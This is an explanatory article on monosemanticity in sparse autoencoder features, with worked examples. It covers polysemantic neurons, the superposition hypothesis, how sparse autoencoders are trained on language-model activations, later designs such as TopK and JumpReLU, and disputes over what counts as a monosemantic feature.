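# Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoder Features

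## Neurons, features and superposition

A part of a neural network is monosemantic if it responds to one thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The distinction comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network computes by breaking it into parts that people can understand. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (October 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported using a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's internal activity into thousands of pieces far more monosemantic than the model's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns from this activity. Much of the evidence consists of judgements by people and other language models about what is interpretable. These judgements are hard to check, and most of the later dispute is about them.

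### Tokens, neurons and activation vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are short chunks of characters. A common English word is usually one token, while a single Arabic character may take two. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it multiplies by) to lower the loss. For language models, the loss is cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, and ln 2 (about 0.69) if the model gave it probability 1/2.

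Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer, the standard design for language models, with only one layer. An attention block first moves information between positions, so that a prediction can depend on earlier words. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer with 512 neurons works on each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and applies a ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is above zero. The neuron then adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running state, from which the model eventually computes its prediction (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

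The activation vector is the list of the layer's 512 activations for one token. It is a point in a 512-dimensional space, where each neuron is one axis. This space is too large to explore point by point, because even if every neuron were only on or off, there would be 2^512 combinations. So any explanation of the layer needs parts that make sense one at a time, and neurons are the obvious candidates.

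### Neurons with several jobs

In image models, individual neurons often correspond to recognisable features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found ones that respond to curves at a particular angle, or to dog heads from any side. They also found a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They concluded that it was not detecting a visual property shared by cats and cars, based on feature visualisation, a technique that adjusts an image step by step until the neuron fires as strongly as possible. The resulting images had whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no subtle common element that they could see.

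Cammarata disputes that reading in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that the field misread its classic examples. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the essay attributes this neuron's behaviour to a V shape that cats and cars share.

The standard example from language is harder to explain away like that. One neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to request a web page) and Korean text.

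An observer can't tell from the firing of a neuron like this alone which of the four things is in the text. The neuron's connections are also hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that can't be considered individually.

### Underlying features as directions

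Polysemantic neurons would matter less if the network's real units were something other than neurons. From here on, an underlying feature means a property of the input that the network represents, whether or not any method has found it. Olah and colleagues proposed that these features correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors.

A direction here is a fixed pattern of activity across neurons. In a layer of three neurons, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) adds 0.6 to the first neuron's activation and 0.8 to the second's for each unit of the feature's strength. A feature with a neuron to itself has a direction such as (1, 0, 0). When several features are present, their patterns add up. If features 1 and 2 have strengths x₁ and x₂ and directions d₁ and d₂, the activation vector is x₁d₁ + x₂d₂. Only this last step has to be linear; the computation that detects a feature in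 the text can be arbitrarily complicated.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this the linear representation hypothesis. The best-known evidence for it comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis also survived a test described in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023). Researchers studying a model that plays the board game Othello found features that did not seem to be directions, but Neel Nanda then found another way of describing the same information in which they were. The hypothesis is still unproven, and the word "feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without committing to any of them.

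### More features than neurons

A layer of 512 neurons can hold at most 512 features if each feature has its own neuron, or its own direction at right angles to all the others. That seems far too few to represent everything a language model has learned. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

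Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector for a word with several senses is a sum of vectors for the separate senses. Olah and colleagues used the term for something they found in InceptionV1. One neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues argued that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

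Why rarity matters is easiest to see with three features and two neurons. Give the features three directions of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−1/2, √3/2)
- feature 3: (−1/2, −√3/2)

The coordinates can be negative here, as they can in a real network before the ReLU. The next layer reads off a feature by taking a weighted sum of the two coordinates, with the feature's own direction as the weights, and then applying a ReLU. The weighted sum of one feature's direction using another's as the weights is −1/2, so an active feature lowers the readings of the other two.

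| Features on, at strength 1 | Activation vector | Weighted sums for features 1, 2, 3 | Readings after the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is on, the overlap causes no error, because it produces only negative numbers, which the ReLU removes. When two are on, each reduces the other's output to half its true strength, an effect called interference. A more sophisticated decoder could still recover both features, since every point in the plane lies between exactly one pair of the three directions. No decoder could recover all three when they are on together, because the vector is then the same as when nothing is on.

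Whether this arrangement reduces error depends on how often features are on together. Suppose each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, and the error is the sum of squared differences between true strengths and readings. Two features on give an error of 1/2 and three give an error of 3, so the expected error is 3p²(1−p) × 1/2 + 3p³, or 1.5p²(1+p). The alternative without superposition is to give features 1 and 2 an axis each and always guess the average value, p, for feature 3, which gives an expected error of p(1−p). If each feature is on 1% of the time, the triangle's error is about 0.00015 and the alternative's is 0.0099, about 65 times larger. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 1/2 the triangle's error is more than twice the alternative's.

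Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks behave in the same way. They trained very small networks to compress synthetic features of differing importance into a layer with fewer dimensions than features, and then recover them. When there were five features and two dimensions, and the features were on most of the time, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network began to store the others too, in overlapping directions. A version without the ReLU never did this, however rare the features were.

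*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) explains the trade-off in terms of how freely features combine. Four on-off neurons have sixteen patterns, so they can represent sixteen coloured shapes, but only one at a time. Features that combine freely need a neuron each, but if features are nearly always off, most combinations go unused and the network can use them for other things.

Language plausibly meets the condition. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people with modest public profiles, such as themselves, who presumably come up in fewer than one in a million tokens.

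It is still a conjecture that superposition occurs in real networks as it does in toy ones. Researchers chose the features in the toy networks, so they could see superposition directly, but nobody has a list of a real model's true features to compare with. Opinion in 2026 is split. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* that there is ample evidence that networks encode features in superposition. The superposition account requires later layers of InceptionV1 to recover the car signal from the dog neurons, but Cammarata, who helped to find the original car circuit, now says that nothing later in the network does this.

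### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes neurons polysemantic. When two neurons represent three features, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists several other causes. In the simplest case, a layer of two neurons represents two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons then respond to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons and the features don't interfere.

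Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off. Its input is one of four equally likely contexts, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next token. Because the neuron has only two states, the model can make only two different predictions.

Suppose first that the neuron fires on A alone. When it is on, the model predicts A's token with certainty and the loss is 0. When it is off, three quarters of the time, the best the model can do is give each of the other three tokens a probability of 1/3, and the loss is ln 3. The average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.82.

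If the neuron fires on both A and B, two tokens remain possible whether it is on or off, so the loss is always ln 2, about 0.69.

The second neuron is polysemantic, and this lowers the model's loss because an even split of the cases carries more information than a lopsided one. Pairing A with C or D would give the same loss, so A and B need not have anything in common. The model does not store the difference between A and B, so no decoder could recover it. There is therefore no superposition, which would require the model to store A and B along separate overlapping directions.

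### The attempt to train monosemantic models

The example explains why the Anthropic team stopped trying to build models without polysemantic neurons. That plan had seemed reasonable in 2022. Elhage and colleagues described three ways to deal with superposition: train models that don't have it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model afterwards, or combine the two. They already had a method for the first that worked in toy networks, which was to penalize the layer's total activation. They expected it to work in real networks too, but to make them perform much worse, and thought that even a poor model with monosemantic neurons would be a valuable research tool. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, also worked on encouraging monosemantic neurons directly.

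Bricken and colleagues tried several ways to force activations to be sparse during training, including models in which only one neuron is active at a time. That rules out superposition, since a feature can't be spread over several neurons if only one may fire. The obstacle was interpretability rather than performance, because the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. Each neuron in such a model is in roughly the same position as the one in the example, where responding to several contexts can give a lower cross-entropy loss than representing one context exactly. They concluded that models trained on cross-entropy will generally end up with polysemantic neurons even where superposition is impossible, and that changes of architecture therefore cannot produce a fully monosemantic language model. The one-neuron calculation alone proves only that this can happen, so the general conclusion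 also relies on their training runs.

The argument applies only to cross-entropy. Under mean squared error, which penalises the squared distance from a target, a monosemantic solution can do as well as a polysemantic one, and sometimes better. Language models don't train on that loss, but a second network can use it to learn to reconstruct a finished model's activation vectors. By May 2023 Anthropic had turned to the second of the three ways, looking for directions in the activations of an ordinary trained model. The team said it aimed either to find superposition in real models or to obtain serious evidence against the approach.

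## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features

Looking for overlapping directions in the activations of a finished model is a case of an older problem, sparse dictionary learning. The input is a large collection of vectors, and the task is to find a set of directions such that every vector is close to a sum of just a few of them. For an activation vector x, that means

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₘ(x)·dₘ

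or x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)·dᵢ for short. The directions dᵢ make up the dictionary. They have length 1 and stay the same for every token, as does the vector b, which stands for whatever the activation vectors have in common. Only the strengths fᵢ(x) depend on the token, and for any one token nearly all of them should be zero.

### Sparse coding in vision research

Cells in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex respond to short edges at a particular place and angle. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparseness could explain this. They took 16 × 16 pixel patches from photographs of landscapes in the American northwest and looked for 192 patterns that could rebuild each patch when added together in different strengths. They minimised a function with two terms, the squared difference between the patch and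 its reconstruction and a penalty that is lower when a few strengths are large and the rest are close to zero. The sum of the absolute strengths was one of three penalties they tried, and all three gave similar results.

For each patch, the algorithm found the best strengths for the current patterns. It adjusted the patterns slightly after every 100 patches. After about 400,000 patches, most of the patterns looked like short edges at various angles and scales, much like those the cells respond to.

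The training objective has no term for edges, so this was good evidence that sparseness can uncover real structure. But physiologists had already measured what the cells respond to, so researchers could compare the patterns with a known answer, and no such answer exists for language models.

The dictionary was also smaller than its input, with 192 patterns for 256 pixels. A follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), covered dictionaries with more elements than the input has dimensions, which is the relevant case if networks use superposition.

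### Why the strengths are hard to recover

Even with the right dictionary, finding the strengths would be difficult. With 512 neurons and 4,096 directions, there are 512 known activations and 4,096 unknown strengths, so infinitely many sets of strengths can fit perfectly. The three directions at 120 degrees from the previous section show the problem on a small scale. They add up to zero, so raising all three strengths by the same amount leaves the activation vector unchanged, and 2·d₂ is the same point as d₁ + 3·d₂ + d₃. The first description is preferable only because it uses one feature instead of three.

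Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when sparsity is enough to determine a vector's description. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) gives an exact condition based on the smallest group of directions in the dictionary that is linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a weighted sum of the others. If a description uses fewer than half as many directions as that group contains, no other description of the same vector is as sparse. For the three directions in a plane, the smallest group has three members, so the guarantee covers only vectors with a single active feature. It fails for two because d₁ + d₂ is the same point as −d₃, which is a sparser description. A sparse autoencoder avoids this particular ambiguity because its feature strengths can't be negative.

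A unique answer can still be hard to find. There are about 4 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 directions out of 4,096, and the general problem of finding the sparsest description is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The usual workaround minimises the sum of the absolute strengths (the L1 norm) instead of how many are non-zero. This problem can be solved efficiently, and it has the same solution if few enough features are active and the directions are far enough from parallel.

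Two bounds in Kutyniok's survey together imply that, for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, the simplest guarantee of this kind can't cover more than 12 active features, however well the directions are spread out. L1 minimisation can work with many more active features than that. But these results assume the dictionary is known. Kutyniok noted in 2012 that there were almost no convergence results for algorithms that also learn the dictionary.

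### A deliberately weak method

Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic algorithms before settling on a simpler method, the sparse autoencoder. Training produces an encoder that estimates the strengths of all the features in one step, using one weighted sum and a ReLU for each feature, rather than solving a new optimisation problem for every activation vector.

They gave two reasons for this choice. First, they believed that capturing the features of a model trained on varied text would take a very large dataset, and an autoencoder can handle billions of activation vectors. Second, a stronger algorithm might find properties that the network doesn't use. If extracting a property from an activation vector takes a long search, the network presumably isn't using that property, because it does no such search. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has nearly the same form as an MLP layer,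 so the two should be about equally good at recovering features from superposition.

The argument about strength is plausible but loose. A deep network can use many layers to decode a feature, so it might decode more than a single encoder step can, but the one-layer model has no further MLP layer after the activations and might decode less.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose the dictionary is to have m learned features. The encoder is a matrix E with one row for each feature, plus a list c of m biases. The decoder is a matrix D whose columns are the directions d₁ to dₘ. For each activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

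- the strengths: f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
- the reconstruction: x̂ = Df + b

and training minimises the average over many activation vectors of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the strengths because the ReLU makes them all zero or positive. The constant λ sets how much sparsity counts relative to accuracy. Training adjusts E, D, b and c using Adam, a standard gradient descent algorithm. With 512 neurons and 4,096 features, they contain about 4.2 million numbers in total.

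For example, the dictionary could be the three directions 120 degrees apart, with the same directions as the rows of the encoder and both biases set to zero.

| Activation vector | Weighted sums | Strengths after the ReLU | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2·d₂ | −1, 2, −1 | 0, 2, 0 | 2·d₂ |
| d₁ + d₂ (= −d₃) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | (d₁ + d₂)/2 |

The autoencoder rebuilds 2·d₂ exactly, but it rebuilds d₁ + d₂ at half its size, with a squared error of 1/4, because of the interference described earlier. Doubling the encoder weights would correct d₁ + d₂, but 2·d₂ would then be rebuilt at twice its size. The formula for the correct strength of feature 1 is different when it is active with feature 2 than when it is active with feature 3, and a single weighted sum can compute only one of the two formulas.

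O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that this is a general limitation. If there are more underlying features than neurons, and two or more features can be on together, then under standard assumptions about the directions, an ideal algorithm would recover some combinations that no encoder of this form can. They also trained autoencoders on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that encoders with an extra layer could give more interpretable features.

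That result is some evidence against the idea that a weak encoder is a safeguard, but it doesn't refute it, because a feature can be easy to interpret even if the network doesn't use it.

The L1 penalty causes a different distortion, known as shrinkage. Suppose feature 2 is on alone with a true strength of 2. If the autoencoder gives it strength f, the squared error is (2 − f)², so with λ = 0.4 the loss is

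(2 − f)² + 0.4f

The slope of this curve is −2(2 − f) + 0.4, which is zero at f = 1.8. The loss there is 0.76, compared with 0.8 at the correct strength. In general, the penalty takes λ/2 off the strength of a feature that is on alone, and removes it completely if its true strength is below λ/2. (Bricken and colleagues averaged the squared error over the 512 coordinates instead of adding it up, so their values of λ are on a different scale.)

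### Training details

Several choices mattered in practice. Bricken and colleagues supported them with intuition and informal comparisons rather than rigorous tests of each one separately.

The encoder subtracts the vector b, a step called the pre-encoder bias, and the decoder adds it back. The neurons' activations are never negative, so the activation vectors lie to one side of the origin. Without b, some learned features would have to stay active on every input to account for the average. On toy data with a constant offset, the autoencoder failed without this bias. Training starts b at the geometric median of the data, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors.

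The directions must have length 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A strength of 0.02 and a direction of length 100 contribute exactly as much to the reconstruction as a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1, but with a hundredth of the penalty. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, who developed the same method in parallel, imposed the constraint for this reason in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023).

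Cunningham and colleagues made the encoder and decoder share weights, as in the worked example, but Bricken and colleagues did not. Cunningham's team expected the direction that detects a feature to be much the same as the direction that represents it, and sharing weights also halves the memory needed. Sharing did not hurt performance on the model's running state, but Cunningham's team saw some loss on MLP activations, which Bricken and colleagues were studying.

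Untied weights help when two features have similar directions, such as (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, a tied encoder without biases gives strengths of 1 and 0.8. An untied encoder with rows (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) gives the correct strengths, 1 and 0, and is also correct when only the second feature is on. Bricken and colleagues found that when features in their trained autoencoders had similar directions, the encoder rows were tilted further apart than the directions. Neel Nanda, who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder row and its direction (1 would mean they point the same way).

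Learned features can also die during training. If a feature's weighted sum plus its bias is below zero for every activation vector, the ReLU always outputs zero, so no gradient reaches the feature's weights and they stop changing. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, they did the following:

1. Find the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps, which is about 100 million activation vectors.
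2. Compute the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen activation vectors.
3. For each dead feature, pick one of these vectors at random, with probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale the chosen vector to length 1 and make it the feature's new direction.
5. Point the feature's encoder row the same way, with a fifth of the average length for living features, and set its bias to zero.
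6. Reset Adam's stored values for all the changed weights.

Resampling restarts dead features where the reconstruction is worst. They fire only weakly at first, so they don't disturb the rest of the dictionary much. Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more features that were probably interpretable. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge.

### The runs on the one-layer model

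The transformer trained on 100 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text. Bricken and colleagues then ran it on 40 million passages, took the activation vectors of 250 tokens from each, and shuffled them. Each autoencoder trained on about 8 billion of these 10 billion vectors, without repeating any. The team had found that more data made the features look sharper.

"Towards Monosemanticity" uses two transformers, A and B, which differ only in their random starting weights, and learns many dictionaries for each. A/1/3450 means feature 3450 from dictionary run 1 on transformer A. Runs A/0 to A/5 have the same λ but increase in size, from 512 features in A/0 to 4,096 in A/1, 16,384 in A/2 and 131,072 in A/5, or 256 per neuron. Most of the detailed results are about A/1.

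Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 are dead, meaning they were not active on any of 100 million test tokens. Another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. Almost none of these 292 are interpretable, and the team thinks they come from the training process rather than the transformer. The later analyses exclude both groups, so figures for the "typical" feature describe the remaining 3,636, or 89% of the dictionary.

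The percentage of features that die varies a lot between setups. In Nanda's replication no features died, but more than half activated extremely rarely, and nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder weights. He couldn't work out what they represented.

It was also difficult to tell whether a run had succeeded. A low reconstruction error isn't enough, since a small λ will produce one without much sparsity. Bricken and colleagues tried a measure based on the total information in the autoencoder and its data, but it didn't generally track sparsity or how interpretable the features seemed. They instead used a combination of the reconstruction error, how often features fired, experiments on toy data, and their own impression of whether the features made sense.

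### Parallel work

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge had proposed sparse autoencoders for this purpose in 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report from the AI safety company Conjecture. Somewhat to their surprise, their autoencoder recovered known features from artificial data, as long as λ was within a range of nearly a factor of ten. The results on a small language model were less clear. Bricken and colleagues credit them for concentrating on sparse autoencoders when the Anthropic team was exploring them as one of several options.

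Cunningham and colleagues built on that report. They worked mainly on the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer, in two open models with several layers, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They too found features that scored higher than neurons on automated measures of interpretability. This matters for the Anthropic result because that result came from a one-layer model, where features affect the scores of possible next tokens almost linearly, which could make them easier to find than in a normal model.

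### Later designs and larger models

Most of the later designs changed how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, treat four as the state of the art:

- TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold. Anything above the threshold passes through unchanged, and anything below it becomes zero.
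- BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.
- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first part has to give a reasonable reconstruction by itself and later parts add detail.

None of these methods needs an L1 penalty, so they can avoid shrinkage. In the earlier example, a JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.2 would leave the strength of 2 unchanged. But these methods normally keep the one-step encoder, so a TopK autoencoder with k = 2 and the same weights would still rebuild d₁ + d₂ at half its size.

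The dictionaries also grew quickly. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The same year, as O'Neill and colleagues recount, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4, more than a hundred times as many as in A/5, and Lieberum and colleagues released a set covering every layer of Google's open Gemma 2 models. At this size, it is harder to run a slower, more accurate algorithm on every activation vector. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) lists as an open question which sparse coding algorithms can handle tens of millions of features.

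In 2026 researchers mostly use the newer designs. Korznikov and colleagues concentrate on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because these designs are popular and do best on a standard benchmark. Their dictionaries have 32 features per dimension of the activation vector, or 73,728 for the small model Gemma-2-2B, and between 80 and 320 features are active on a typical token. The ReLU with an L1 penalty is still used as a baseline and as the textbook example. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book-length text from October, presents it as the basic form and JumpReLU as a refinement. The encoder has changed least. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), also from October, still describes standard autoencoders as using a restricted encoder that can miss better sparse descriptions.

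### From the loss to monosemanticity

The reasons for expecting learned features to be monosemantic fit together as an argument:

1. The network represents more underlying features than it has neurons.
2. Each underlying feature is a direction, and the directions of the active features add up to the activation vector.
3. Only a few underlying features are active on any one token.
4. An autoencoder that minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty will learn those directions.
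5. Therefore each learned feature matches one underlying feature, and is monosemantic.

Premises 1 to 3 together make up the superposition hypothesis. Premise 4 is a claim about the method, and it could be false even if the hypothesis is true. Korznikov and colleagues call this claim a fundamental premise of sparse autoencoders. Compressed sensing makes it plausible but doesn't prove it, and tests on artificial data, where researchers know the true features, have had mixed results.

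The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that each underlying feature corresponds to a single human concept. But a direction could contribute to the network's computation without matching any such concept.

The loss is computed from activation vectors, their reconstructions and feature strengths, and uses neither the text nor its meaning. If someone paired each activation vector with a random token from the dataset, training would produce the same dictionary, but every feature would seem to fire at random.

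Training didn't reward interpretability, which makes the interpretable features that do appear more impressive. Bricken and colleagues make a similar point about a feature's effects on the model's predictions, which can serve as a check because training ignores them too. However, human judgement still played a part, since the team based its choices partly on whether features seemed interpretable.

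The loss can be lower when a learned feature combines two underlying ones. Suppose "red" and "square" are underlying features with directions at right angles, and each is either off or on at strength 1. If the autoencoder has one learned feature for each, the penalty when both are on is 2λ. A third learned feature, with a direction halfway between those two, can produce the same activation vector alone at a strength of √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41λ. A one-step encoder can switch the separate features off whenever red and square occur together, leaving only the combined feature on. So if the dictionary has room, training can lower the loss by adding a feature for red squares. That feature is monosemantic only if "red square" counts as a single concept.

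## What it means for a feature to be monosemantic

Researchers use "monosemantic" for several different properties, and "responds to one thing" leaves many cases open. Instead of starting from a formal definition, Bricken and colleagues took a few learned features, guessed a context for each (such as Hebrew text), and tried to establish five claims:

1. Specificity: when the feature is active, the context is usually present.
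2. Sensitivity: when the context is present, the feature is usually active.
3. Downstream effect: the feature changes the model's predictions in a way that fits the context.
4. No matching neuron: the feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Universality: dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar feature.

*Towards Monosemanticity* puts particular effort into specificity because it is the most direct test for polysemanticity. Suppose a text contains 1,000 tokens of Hebrew, and a feature fires on 100 tokens, 95 of them Hebrew. Its specificity for Hebrew is 95% and its sensitivity is 9.5%. The feature misses most of the Hebrew, perhaps because other features cover the rest, but that doesn't make it polysemantic. A neuron that fires on all the Hebrew and an equal amount of Korean is polysemantic, with 100% sensitivity for Hebrew but only 50% specificity.

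High specificity is informative only when the context is fairly rare. If 90% of tokens are English, a feature that fires at random has a specificity of about 90% for English.

Downstream effects and universality are mainly evidence that a feature is real. If a feature affects predictions in a way that fits its interpretation, that is evidence that the network uses it. Finding the same feature in another model makes it unlikely that the feature is an accident of one training run, although the method could also produce the same artefact every time. The absence of a matching neuron only shows that the autoencoder found something new, and a feature that does match a neuron can still be perfectly monosemantic.

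### Properties that are easy to confuse with monosemanticity

Neither monosemanticity nor sparsity implies the other. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles. It would be polysemantic even though it would be active on perhaps 0.01% of tokens.

Interpretability depends partly on the observer. One feature in dictionary A/1 seemed to fire on an arbitrary subset of base64 strings (base64 writes binary data as letters and digits) until Bricken and colleagues noticed that these strings encoded ordinary text. The feature was just as monosemantic before they noticed. Conversely, a polysemantic neuron can be easy to describe, such as one that responds to cat faces and car fronts.

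A set of features is disentangled when each one encodes a separate factor with little overlap. Two copies of a feature that fires only on Hebrew are not disentangled, but each is monosemantic in the ordinary sense. Zhang and Wang treat such redundancy as a separate fault. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition, in which a monosemantic feature must also be the only one that represents its concept well.

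A monosemantic feature can also split into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. The 512-feature dictionary has one base64 feature, while the 4,096-feature dictionary has three, including one mainly for letters and one mainly for digits. The broader feature is still monosemantic if base64 counts as one concept.

Researchers disagree about whether a monosemantic feature must affect the model's computation. A learned feature could fire only on Hebrew while its direction has no effect on anything the network does next. Zhang and Wang treat monosemanticity as a relation between units and concepts, so this feature qualifies whether or not the network uses it. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues for a definition that excludes it, under which a unit is monosemantic if it maps onto a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation and splitting it further would not improve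 the explanation at the chosen level of detail. Under this definition, a coherent set of activating inputs is inconclusive evidence of monosemanticity, and a short description is desirable for human readers but not required.

This disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects what counts as evidence. If monosemanticity is defined in terms of causal variables, reading the texts on which a feature fires cannot establish it, and the claim about downstream effects becomes central.

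### More monosemantic than neurons, or completely monosemantic

Bricken and colleagues say their most important claim is that dictionary learning can extract features that are significantly more monosemantic than neurons. They do not believe the features are completely monosemantic, since some polysemanticity may be hidden in weak activations.

Learned features could be more monosemantic than neurons even if every feature were polysemantic. A feature that responds mostly to Hebrew and occasionally to Russian is still more monosemantic than a neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean. So examples of polysemantic features don't refute the claim by themselves. Evidence that neurons are more monosemantic than they look would weaken it more.

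Being purer than a neuron isn't enough for some uses of a feature. For example, Bricken and colleagues suggest monitoring a network for the activation of a specific feature. Such a monitor gives a false alarm whenever the feature fires on something other than what it is meant to detect, which could still happen often.

### Neuron 489: many languages or one concept?

Neuron 489 of transformer A (A/neurons/489) is the neuron whose activations correlate most with those of both the Arabic-script feature and the Hebrew feature. It fires on various non-English languages, and the tokens whose scores it raises most include Russian and Korean ones. Bricken and colleagues call this a mixture and say it makes sense as a form of superposition, because languages are essentially mutually exclusive.

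But "non-English text" is also a reasonable concept. Arabic script accounts for only a small share of the neuron's activity, but it also makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens. The small share is therefore consistent with a detector of non-English text as well as with an arbitrary mixture that mostly leaves Arabic out. A better test would compare how often the neuron fires on text in each language. A non-English detector should fire at a similar rate on every non-English language, including those nobody had in mind when proposing the description.

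Even a clear result would not completely settle the matter, since the Arabic-script feature is also a mixture of languages. It fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. The verdict on each unit depends on the concepts an observer starts with:

| Set of concepts | Neuron 489 | Arabic-script feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual languages | several | several |
| Writing systems | several | one |
| English and non-English | one | one (it covers only part of "non-English") |

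Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity only relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. Härle and colleagues likewise accept that a feature can be monosemantic under one set of concepts and polysemantic under another.

The learned feature does at least as well as the neuron in every row, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any absolute claim about either, at least for nested sets of concepts like these. The order could be different for a set that cuts across languages, such as topics.

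### "The" in physics writing

Many learned features respond to a particular token in a particular context. Dictionary A/4 has more than a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the". One feature in A/2 fires on "the" in writing about gravitation and field theory, and makes words such as "Lagrangian" and "spacetime" more likely to come next.

A feature for "the" in physics writing involves two concepts, a word and a subject, but it fires only when both are present. A polysemantic neuron fires when either of two unrelated things is present. This difference between "and" and "or" is a good reason to count "the" in physics writing as one concept. It can't be the whole answer, because the same inputs can also be described with "or", as "the" in texts about gravity, or in texts about quantum fields, and so on.

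The feature's effect provides another reason, because predicting the noun phrases of physics is a single function. A/0/341, a feature in the smallest dictionary, fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical prose, but also on "special" and "this". Noun phrases follow all three words, and the feature raises the scores of words that appear in mathematical noun phrases, such as "denominator". Its effect is therefore more uniform than the list of words it fires on would suggest.

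### Clean at the top, mixed at the bottom

Bricken and colleagues warn that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to anyone who checks only their strongest activations. Learned features can have the same problem. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows a feature from an autoencoder trained on an image model that activates most strongly on pictures of polar bears and ice, but whose weaker activations include pictures of sports and food.

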